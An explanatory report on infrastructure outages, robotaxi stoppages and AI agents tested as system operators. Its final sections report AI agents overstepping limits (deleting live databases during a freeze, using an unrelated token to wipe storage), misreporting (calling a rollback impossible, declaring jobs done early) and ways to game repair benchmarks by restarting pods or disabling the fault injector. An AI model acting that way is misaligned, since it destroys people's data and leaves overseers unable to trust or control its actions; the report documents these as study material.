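If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would need about 2.1 million hours of work, or more than 1,000 years for one person. Divided evenly among CrowdStrike's roughly 29,000 main customers, the work would come to about 73 hours each, which a few technicians could do in days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) put the share of Windows sensors online at more than 97% of the previous level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly people repaired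 the others. The recovery depended on thousands of separate organisations having their own staff. A company that had replaced its technicians with a small remote centre would have had much more trouble.

Software could have done this repair without planning. A computer that crashes three times in a row while starting could automatically go back to the last set of rules that worked. But an attacker might then crash a machine on purpose to make it drop its newest protection. Designers would have to decide which risk was worse, and the answer is probably different for a hospital's computers than for a bank's.

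### Staged rollout and its cost

CrowdStrike had sent these rules to customers without a staged rollout. It now sends new rules to a small test group, then to successively larger groups, pausing at each stage to look for crashes. Customers can also choose when they receive the rules.

A staged rollout would have limited the damage in July 2024, because the fault appeared almost immediately. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, the CrowdStrike update would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Staging greatly reduces the size of a failure, although it does not make a faulty update less likely.

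Delaying a security update for testing leaves a known flaw open to attack, and releasing the update helps attackers find the flaw. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) quotes a Google warning that attackers use AI to scan software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes, and build an attack on it without human involvement. Any machine that has not yet received the update is then vulnerable to that attack.

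Suppose a company has a million machines and updates 1% of them immediately, another 9% after one day, and the remaining 90% after three days. The average machine waits 2.8 days. Suppose one update in 10,000 breaks every machine it reaches, and the first group always reveals the fault. Updating every machine immediately breaks an average of 100 machines per update, while the staged rollout breaks one. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, staging is worthwhile unless attackers break into more than about 35 of every million waiting machines a day.

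Attackers probably don't use most software flaws. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). That is about 1.4%, though the true share may be higher because some attacks go unnoticed. A company could install updates slowly for most flaws and quickly for the few that attackers are using, but it would have to identify those few in time.

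The rollout system can also fail. In September 2020, Microsoft prepared a change to the service that signs people in to its products. Microsoft normally sends such changes to a test group with no customer data and then to four larger groups over several days, but a defect in the rollout software sent this one to every group at once, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*. Engineers knew within five minutes that something was wrong, but the automatic rollback failed because the rollout system's records were corrupt. They had to bypass the system and change the settings by hand, and finished about two and a half hours after the problems started.

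### A flaw that waited three months

Some flaws get through a staged rollout because they appear only under unusual conditions. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, went down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services had problems, and some cancelled operations, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

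Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, traced the failure to gateway servers, which pass customers' requests to Exchange and other services. A fix that Microsoft began installing in July contained a defect called lock contention. Under certain loads, many tasks queued for the same shared resource, and the server stopped responding. Microsoft had installed the fix in stages over several weeks without seeing a problem, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Its load tests missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

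The outage required two other events. About 15 hours earlier, the chat and meetings service Teams had moved its traffic to the same gateway as Exchange. An unrelated problem had also taken nearly 14% of the gateway's servers out of service, which by itself would raise the load on each remaining server by about 16%. Servers began to fail at the busiest time of the American day.

The gateway's automation then made the failure worse. It normally protects users by redirecting their requests from a failed server to healthy ones. This time load was causing the failures, so every redirected request made another failure more likely. With 80% of the servers down, each remaining server would receive five times its usual load. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that the failure passed 80% in less than two hours. Barriers between groups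 of servers should have contained the failure, but they failed because of a separate problem.

As at AWS, the overload kept itself going, because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Microsoft's automatic recovery was not designed for such a broad failure, and that its usual tools could not quickly undo a change several months old. Engineers had to write an update that removed the defect. They then took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again, and returned it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

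A rule that refused some requests when the remaining servers were nearly full would probably have kept part of the service running. This is like cutting off some of Cleveland's electricity customers in 2003 to save the rest of the grid. Microsoft plans to divide the gateway's capacity and make its failure zones smaller, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Smaller zones limit how many customers one overload can affect, but each zone has less spare capacity.

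### Did faster patching cause the outages of November 2026?

In the five days after the Exchange failure, the FAA ordered a ground stop and United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages. US officials said that AI models had found thousands of software flaws and that organisations were breaking their own systems in the rush to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also blamed patching for short-term disruption.

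The organisations' own statements give this limited support. The source for most of the causes below is the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

| Organisation | Cause it gave | Evidence that security patching was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Defect in a July fix, extra load and missing capacity | None. Microsoft did not state the purpose of the fix |
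| FAA | Newly installed router | None. The router was part of an equipment replacement |
| United Airlines | Technical issue | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | Internal software bug | None |
| Apple | Internal update | Possible, but Apple did not describe the update |
| Marriott | Technical issue | None |
| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | Clayton attributed the outage to patches for PHP, a programming language used by many websites |

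Only the NSA outage has been specifically linked to patching, and that link comes from the official who proposed the general explanation. The two largest failures fit that explanation poorly, since Microsoft's fix had been in place for more than three months and the FAA's contractor was replacing old routers. On 22 November, Clayton gave a broader explanation, saying that old systems needed upgrades for performance as well as security and that interruptions would follow (Townhall, *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages*, 2026). That covers the FAA outage and perhaps Microsoft's, but it could cover almost any outage that follows a change.

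Faster patching could still be making outages more common. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security company Qualys reported in The Business Times. One update can fix many flaws, so the number of risky changes may have grown much less. Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded another security company, said that organisations often install emergency patches in core systems within hours and without full testing. If he is right, they are giving up some of the protection of a staged rollout just as the number of changes rises.

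The timing of the outages proves little about whether they shared a cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in such a short time were statistically unlikely to be a coincidence and suggested a shared cause. Whether that is right depends on how often such outages normally happen. If independent outages of this size happened once a week on average, six or more would occur in about one week in 1,700, but if they happened three times a week, that would occur in about one week in 12. Journalists also report smaller outages more readily after a large one, which makes a cluster look tighter. The United outage, for instance, lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights.

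### Hochstein's conjecture

In several of these failures, a part meant to keep the service running helped bring it down. Hochstein described this pattern in 2017, nine years before his forecast about AI agents, in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* on his blog, Surfing Complexity. He proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person trying to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour by a part whose main purpose is reliability.

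In his slides, Hochstein (2018) gave three AWS failures as examples. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory fault. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service. In 2017, engineers were investigating a slow billing system when one of them mistyped a command to remove some servers. Hochstein drew his conjecture from these cases, so they can't also be used to test it.

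Later failures mostly fit it. AWS's redundant Enactors overwrote each other's work in 2025, Microsoft's traffic management spread the Exchange failure, and its rollout system caused the 2020 sign-in failure. In another Microsoft outage, according to The Stack, an emergency power-off system activated unexpectedly and cut power to part of a data centre. CrowdStrike fits only if security software counts as a reliability measure. The November 2025 failure at Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, doesn't clearly fit. Its network failed after an important file doubled in size and spread to its machines.

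This is a weak test because these are famous failures, not a random sample. AWS promises a public summary only for failures with broad and significant effects, so we can't tell from its summaries whether reliability features are involved less often in small failures. A proper test would need counts of the causes of all outages and an estimate of how much of each system exists for reliability. If half of a cloud company's software exists for reliability, half of its failures would involve that software even if it were no more dangerous than the rest.

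The conjecture could also be true of a system whose protections work very well. Suppose ordinary faults would cause 100 outages a year, and protective software prevents 99 of them but causes two of its own. Protective software is involved in two of the three remaining outages, but the total has fallen by 97. The software could still do more harm than good if the outages it causes are much larger than the ones it prevents, which is plausible for software that can act on every machine. Hochstein explains the conjecture by complexity. In Surfing Complexity's *Dijkstra never took a biology course* (2025), he argues that large systems become more reliable by adding features, which also make the whole system more complex.

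An AI agent that repaired cloud services would match both parts of the conjecture, because it would be a reliability feature that intervened in minor incidents. Hochstein points out that such an agent needs permission to act without human approval. Companies could limit that permission, as AWS plans to limit its load balancers, for example by capping how many servers the agent can restart in an hour. A cap would have slowed such an agent in November 2026, when Microsoft's engineers had to restart servers in very large groups, sometimes more than half a region at a time.

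## Robotaxi fleets in the San Francisco blackout of 2025

Designers can build a machine to stop and contact a person instead of improvising. Companies now run thousands of robotaxis, or driverless taxis, this way. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco caused many cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, to send staff the same query at about the same time. The staff could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked traffic, buses and an ambulance.

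### How a robotaxi gets help

A Waymo car's own software steers and brakes. When the software can't interpret a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent and can follow or reject the answer. The agents don't watch cars between questions. Answers normally arrive within seconds, and the software usually resolves the question on its own, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

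This lets a few people serve a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty worldwide at about 70 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough only if few cars need help at once. Nobody outside the companies knows how often cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, found that all seven refused to disclose the figure.

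Agents also make mistakes. The same report cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Agents also have little power to move a car, so if the software doesn't move it, somebody has to go to the car. Waymo says that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 3 km/h, but that they have done so only in training.

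### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The timeline combines an article by Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo's (2026) answers to state regulators, and the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

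| Pacific Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins. It peaks about two hours later |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote assistance rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
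| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

The cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe to cross, and the car waited for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

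According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours. The company doesn't explain in its filing why requests surged at about 5 p.m. The sun set around then, which may have made unlit signals harder to recognise.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, but even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of their 7,000 crossings without a long wait. The county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a later city hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

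These figures are a poor measure of the harm the stops did, which depends on where they happened and how long they lasted. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many others because its staff were busy with the emergency.

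### How a small staff falls behind

An invented example shows how a backlog like this can form. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet a dark signal every two minutes, and the software sends a help request at one signal in 20. That makes 25 requests a minute. Twelve agents who each answer one request a minute would fall behind by 13 requests every minute.

The backlog grows more slowly as it gets longer, because waiting cars don't reach more signals. After an hour, about 400 cars have stopped. The number levels off at about 520, when the 480 cars still moving send only 12 requests a minute. By then, a car that sends a new request waits about 43 minutes for an answer.

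On an ordinary day, the same 12 agents would seem more than enough. If each car needed help once every 200 minutes, independently of the others, requests would average five a minute and exceed 12 in only about one minute in 500. The blackout was another common-cause problem, except that the cars had the same question for the agents rather than the same fault.

Doubling the staff to 24 agents would reduce the number of stopped cars in a blackout to about 40, but the agents would be busy only a fifth of the time on ordinary days. Changing the software to send a request at one signal in 50 would cut requests to ten a minute, which the original 12 agents could handle.

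Waymo's actual figures don't fit this example well. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened in the hour before the suspension, a request at one crossing in 20 would have produced only about six requests a minute. So either the cars sent requests much more often than that, or answers took much longer than a minute, or very few agents were free. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

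Another possibility is that Waymo managed its queue of requests badly. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates about this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has seen companies sort and assign requests poorly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who took requests in order might clear a car to go while the car in front was still waiting for an answer.

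### Waiting in a traffic lane

A metro train can stop safely because nothing else uses its track, but a car that stops at a junction blocks other traffic. The industry calls a car's safe state a "minimal risk condition", and Smith wants the definition to set a minimum standard. He argues that if a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it may not deserve to be classed as level 4, the level of automation that needs no human to take over.

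Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This is partly fair, since Waymo could have suspended the service sooner. But making a car wait at a junction for an answer, however long it takes, is also a software design decision.

When a blackout gives a thousand human drivers the same problem, each one solves it at their own junction without waiting in a queue for advice. Sharing a pool of agents across a robotaxi fleet saves labour only while the cars need help at different times.

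The cars had a workable rule for dark signals and usually followed it successfully. They seem to have lacked a good rule for what to do when nobody replied to their requests, such as pulling over where there was space after waiting a minute. Pulling over may be difficult on a crowded street, but it is a much narrower skill than general problem-solving, so the blackout doesn't prove that the cars needed human-like planning.

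The second route to human help was also overloaded. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, because the blackout had raised the number of 911 calls by about 40%. Eventually, the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

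### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information, so they send fewer queries about dark signals. An alert for sudden increases in these queries also lets staff react earlier. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

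Marking a region is a sensible fix, because one decision settles the same question for every car there. In Ashby's terms, it raises *k*. But Waymo introduced the confirmation checks for safety, and with fewer checks, cars will sometimes cross where they would previously have waited. Waymo's filing gives no estimate of the added risk. A wrong setting for a region could also affect hundreds of cars, whereas an agent's wrong advice sent one car past a school bus.

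The official inquiries established some of the consequences but not the full cause. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told state regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The fire department recorded three. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves, while the city counted at least four incidents. The city could not investigate much further because Waymo keeps detailed data on the location and length of stops confidential.

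San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as fleets grow, and to have companies test them in exercises with city agencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make companies keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

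California adopted new rules in April 2026. They require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and let local officials send electronic orders to keep driverless cars out of emergency areas, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The 30-second rule should shorten the time dispatchers spend on hold, but a stalled car still has to be moved. Conklin (2026) points out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing state law did not require companies to send anyone to a stalled vehicle. A bill before the state Assembly that August proposed standards for local technicians as well as remote staff.

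### Later stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

Three days after the emergency rules took effect, Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again, this time because of a crowd of more than 100,000 people at the Fourth of July fireworks. More than 30 cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, others stopped in traffic lanes, and shuttle buses were trapped behind them, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Some of the city's stalled Waymo cars had run out of battery and needed towing, Pho (2026) reports in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

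A setting for blackouts could not have helped with this. The two events had different triggers but similar results, which supports the argument's first step, that systems sooner or later meet conditions outside their operating envelope. A more general rule might have worked for both, such as not sending cars into any area where many others were already stuck.

The largest comparable stoppage outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries and said passengers could get out safely, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the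 city, so the failure may have stopped about a tenth of them.

Police gave the cause only as a "system failure". A column on the Chinese news site iFeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific but unofficial explanation. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and responded by stopping where they were, and several vehicles behind them didn't brake in time and hit them. It adds that the emergency buttons and phones in the cars didn't get passengers effective help.

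If that is right, the Wuhan cars had a worse problem than Waymo's. Help was slow in San Francisco because too many cars needed it, but extra agents could not have helped the cars in Wuhan, which had no connection. Smith notes that Waymo's cars would also have lost remote assistance if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications. Waymo also needs some way to get its new blackout setting to the cars.

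*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months and resumed them in July. The iFeng column describes a draft national standard under which a car must handle the situation with its own software when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Under that standard, calling a person couldn't be the only fallback. The car's software would have to make the difficult decisions, although a good rule for leaving the road might cover many of them.

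### Crash rates on ordinary days

The evidence on crashes is much more favourable. Waymo says that its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to the magazine Entrepreneur. If human drivers had 100 such crashes over a given distance, Waymo's cars would have six. Chance could plausibly move that count to anywhere from about two to 13, so luck alone could not explain such a large difference.

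A bigger concern is which human drivers the comparison includes. An average that covers fast rural roads or older cars without modern safety equipment would make any new city taxi look good. The figure also comes from Waymo itself. To check it, independent researchers would need to compare crashes on the same streets, at the same times of day and in similar weather.

Even an accurate crash rate would be a poor measure of performance in emergencies. In February 2026, Waymo's fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day. At that rate, 829 cars would cover about 158,000 miles in a day, less than 0.1% of the fleet's yearly total. If those cars had crashed ten times as often as usual throughout the day of the blackout, the yearly crash rate would have risen by less than 1%, and it would not have reflected the ambulance's 40-minute delay.

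If Waymo's figure is roughly right, its cars probably prevent much more harm over a year than they caused on 20 December. A larger emergency could change that. Koopman told Reuters that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, which could damage roads, power lines and phone networks at the same time, when ambulances and fire engines most need clear streets.

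## AI agents as operators of computer systems: tests and accidents

An AI agent in charge of a computer system can keep investigating a problem and try a repair itself, whereas a robotaxi that can't interpret a junction waits for a person's answer. This makes the agent closer to having the planning ability that the argument's third step calls for. Researchers have tested agents mainly on cloud software, because they can break it on purpose and rebuild it within minutes. In one of the newest tests, the best agents complete somewhat more than half of the repairs, and some failed attempts do extra damage. Companies have also given agents access to live systems, and in at least four cases an agent deleted a database or an environment that people were using.

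### How researchers test an agent

Most of the tests use Kubernetes, software that keeps many small programs running across a group of machines. An online shop might have one program for the basket, one for payments and one for recommendations, each running in a unit called a pod. The programs call one another over a network, so a fault in one often shows up first in another.

AIOpsLab, a set of tests from Microsoft Research, follows the usual pattern. According to *RIVA* (2026), it sets up an application, sends it artificial customer traffic, introduces faults, and exports logs and measurements for the agent to study. *AOI* (2026) counts 86 tasks covering 26 types of fault. The agent has to detect a problem in 32 of them, locate one in 28, and explain the cause of one in 13. Only the remaining 13 require a repair. In another benchmark, OpenRCA, the agent receives recorded data from 335 real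 failures and has to name the cause of each, but it doesn't repair anything.

Repairs are harder to score than diagnoses. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a repair passes in the AIOpsLab benchmark if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench, a similar benchmark, if the alert clears. A repair can pass either test while the fault remains. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple loop that keeps restarting pods can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair tasks without fixing anything. It adds that an agent in AIOpsLab or ITBench could find the program that injects the fault and switch it off.

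The SREGym benchmark has 90 tasks and scores diagnosis and repair separately. Another AI model compares the agent's written diagnosis with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and the agent passes with seven favourable answers. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, this model agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. To score the repair, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy again.

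### One fault, step by step

In one SREGym task, a hotel booking site stays overloaded after the trigger is gone. A similar overload prolonged the AWS failure of October 2025.

1. The benchmark software configures the site's programs to give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times.
2. It sends the site 3,000 requests a second, which leaves the site vulnerable to any further load.
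3. It briefly overloads the processors. Requests time out, and the programs all retry at once.
4. The extra load on the processors ends, but the retries keep the site overloaded.
5. The agent reads logs, measurements and the paths of individual requests, then submits a diagnosis. It doesn't learn whether the diagnosis was right.
6. The agent changes what it thinks is wrong in the live system and submits again. The benchmark software then checks whether the site has recovered.

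If every attempt failed, 30 retries would turn 3,000 requests a second into 93,000 attempts a second.

Tasks of this kind also include a limit on processing power or memory, which produces no error messages. The intended repair is to remove the limit and restart the programs. The agents reliably found the faulty setting in the application, but no agent identified both causes in any run. They sometimes restored the service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the programs. In a similar task, where the faulty setting controlled how programs free memory, one agent blamed a nonexistent network delay and never restarted anything.

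Agents often repair faults they have misdiagnosed. On SREGym, they repaired 68% to 89% of the faults they diagnosed correctly and 22% to 62% of those they diagnosed wrongly. Some corrected themselves after their first attempt failed, and others recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work.

People also repair systems before they know the cause of a fault. In 1990, AT&T's engineers stabilised the network before they found the faulty instruction. But restarting a program clears many different faults, and software following a fixed rule can do it, so repair scores probably overstate how much planning the agents do.

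### Scores so far

When researchers introduced the OpenRCA benchmark, the best model identified the cause of about 11% of the failures, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). *DataTrace* (2026) reports that strong models still solved well under half of them by November 2026. In OpenRCA 2.0, researchers also checked the chain of causes behind each answer and found that the evidence did not properly support a large share of the correct answers.

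Agents score higher on SREGym, although scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. In results from May 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, correctly diagnosed and repaired 61% of the faults.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 12 tasks, including one in which the agent restores power to a physical machine through its remote-control hardware. The best combination of agent and model, Claude Code with Fable 5, completed 28 of 36 attempts (78%) perfectly.

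Incident-Arena includes newer models and stricter rules. Fu and colleagues built 20 tasks around a chat service, an online shop and business-management software, and gave each agent an hour per task and narrow permissions. After the agent finishes, the service must stay healthy under continuing traffic for three minutes, and the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger. The agent must also not have changed anything outside the permitted scope. The table gives averages over all reasoning settings, which control how much a model deliberates before it acts.

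| Model | Developer | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 44% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 28% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 26% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 26% |

At its best setting, GPT-6 Astra passed about 64% of attempts. With only 20 tasks and three attempts at each setting, the gap between the top two models could be due to chance. The gaps between versions are larger, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50% more attempts than Claude Opus 5. More deliberation helped much less than a newer version did. Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest deliberation setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

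Fu and colleagues cite a test on DBA-Bench, a set of 106 faults in a widely used database program. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. The two models at the top of the table were released after that test and would probably do better, but they would have to improve on the 17.9% more than fivefold to match the administrators.

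### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

The argument about infrastructure concerns faults that nobody foresaw, so an average over mostly familiar faults is a poor guide. SREGym allows a rough comparison between familiar and unfamiliar faults. It includes 34 tasks from earlier benchmarks, 43 new tasks with similar faults, and 13 with faults or patterns of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as damaged disks and self-sustaining overloads.

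| Agent and model | Tasks from earlier benchmarks | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 18% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 28% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 58% | 15% |

The percentages count runs in which the agent got both the diagnosis and the repair right. They are imprecise because there were only 13 new tasks. Claude Code even scored 49% on these tasks when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, which should have made them harder. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

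In one test, a damaged disk returned occasional errors when programs read from it, and the databases on that machine crashed. Across nine runs, none of the three agents tested suggested that the hardware might be faulty or ran a standard disk check. They blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's error handling.

Clark and colleagues also found that agents tend to settle on the first abnormality they see. In one task, the program that serves a shop's web pages lacked a required setting, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected that program in any run. Stratus attributed the problem to a low memory limit elsewhere, and Claude Code attributed it to the system that records requests. This habit would have seriously hindered the investigation on Singapore's Circle Line, where the train causing the trouble had no visible fault.

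Like all such tests, SREGym includes only faults that its designers thought of, and this is true even of its new ones. Researchers can keep a fault out of an agent's instructions, but they can't easily tell whether the model's training data included something similar. The scores on new kinds of failure are the best available evidence of how well agents improvise, but they may overstate that ability.

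### Repairs that do damage

According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym do not check for collateral damage. Under such scoring, an agent could clear a jam by deleting customers' waiting orders and still pass. Incident-Arena and DBA-Bench check for harm, and InfraBench partly does.

In Incident-Arena, the agents usually found the problem quickly and made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 attempts they made every change in the model solution, but 672 of these still failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the system had not recovered when the agent declared the job finished. Nearly all the others broke a safety condition. In 38 cases, for example, the agent set a limit on database connections correctly and later raised it too far.

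Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a service worked, 80.9% on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The last figure comes from only two tasks, but none of the 18 combinations of agent and model cleaned up completely.

An agent can do damage just by investigating. In one InfraBench task, the agent had to recover a database using a log of recent changes. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations opened the database before copying the log, which could make the database program discard the evidence they needed. Limiting an agent to investigation is therefore safe only if its access really is read-only.

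A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a suitable repair. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 302 incidents in an online shop. When models correctly identified both the faulty program and the type of fault, they still chose an invalid repair in 39.5% to 62% of cases. For example, a model might restart a program when the fault was in the system that looks up network addresses.

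Vague instructions add to the risk. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Fu et al., 2026) tested agents on harmless but incomplete requests, which are common in this kind of work. The agents acted outside the intended limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

Researchers can test whether an agent does more good than harm by comparing it with doing nothing. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) made this comparison in runs of about 90 minutes with around 60 overlapping faults. Each fault lasted four to 12 minutes before the benchmark software removed it, and the agent could act every two minutes. The study tested nine AI methods, each with two fairly cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and a fixed set of rules that used no AI model.

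No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. In six of the 18 combinations of AI method and model, users had worse service than if nobody had acted. Five of the six used Kimi K2.5, and the worst increased disruption by 50%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, eight of the nine methods reduced disruption. The fixed rules increased it by 11%, although they came second in the overall score, which rewards diagnosis as well as repair.

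These comparisons are rough because each figure averages one run on each of three applications. The method with the least disruption, 23% less than with no action, repaired no faults. It may have eased the symptoms, or conditions may have differed between runs. The researchers also made faults arrive much faster than they normally would. Results might improve with stronger models and more time, but a large infrastructure failure can also produce dozens of problems at once.

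### The Kiro and PocketOS accidents

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly caused a 13-hour interruption by deleting and recreating an environment, the set of resources and settings in which a service runs. Amazon blames access permissions and says the interruption affected one service in one region.

In April 2026, a coding agent was working in the test environment of PocketOS, a software company, when its login details didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live customer database and its backups. PocketOS's founder says the deletion took nine seconds. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes this accident and two others.

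| Accident | What the agent did | What made the damage possible | How the service or data came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes | The agent could change the live database | The platform's rollback, which the agent had called impossible |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Deleted and recreated an environment | Access permissions, according to Amazon | The interruption ended after 13 hours |
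| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Ran a command that destroys infrastructure, using an out-of-date record of what existed | The command could delete the database and its automatic snapshots | AWS staff found an internal snapshot a day later |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a storage volume with a token from an unrelated file | The token allowed too much, and the backups were on the same volume | Railway restored its own backups |

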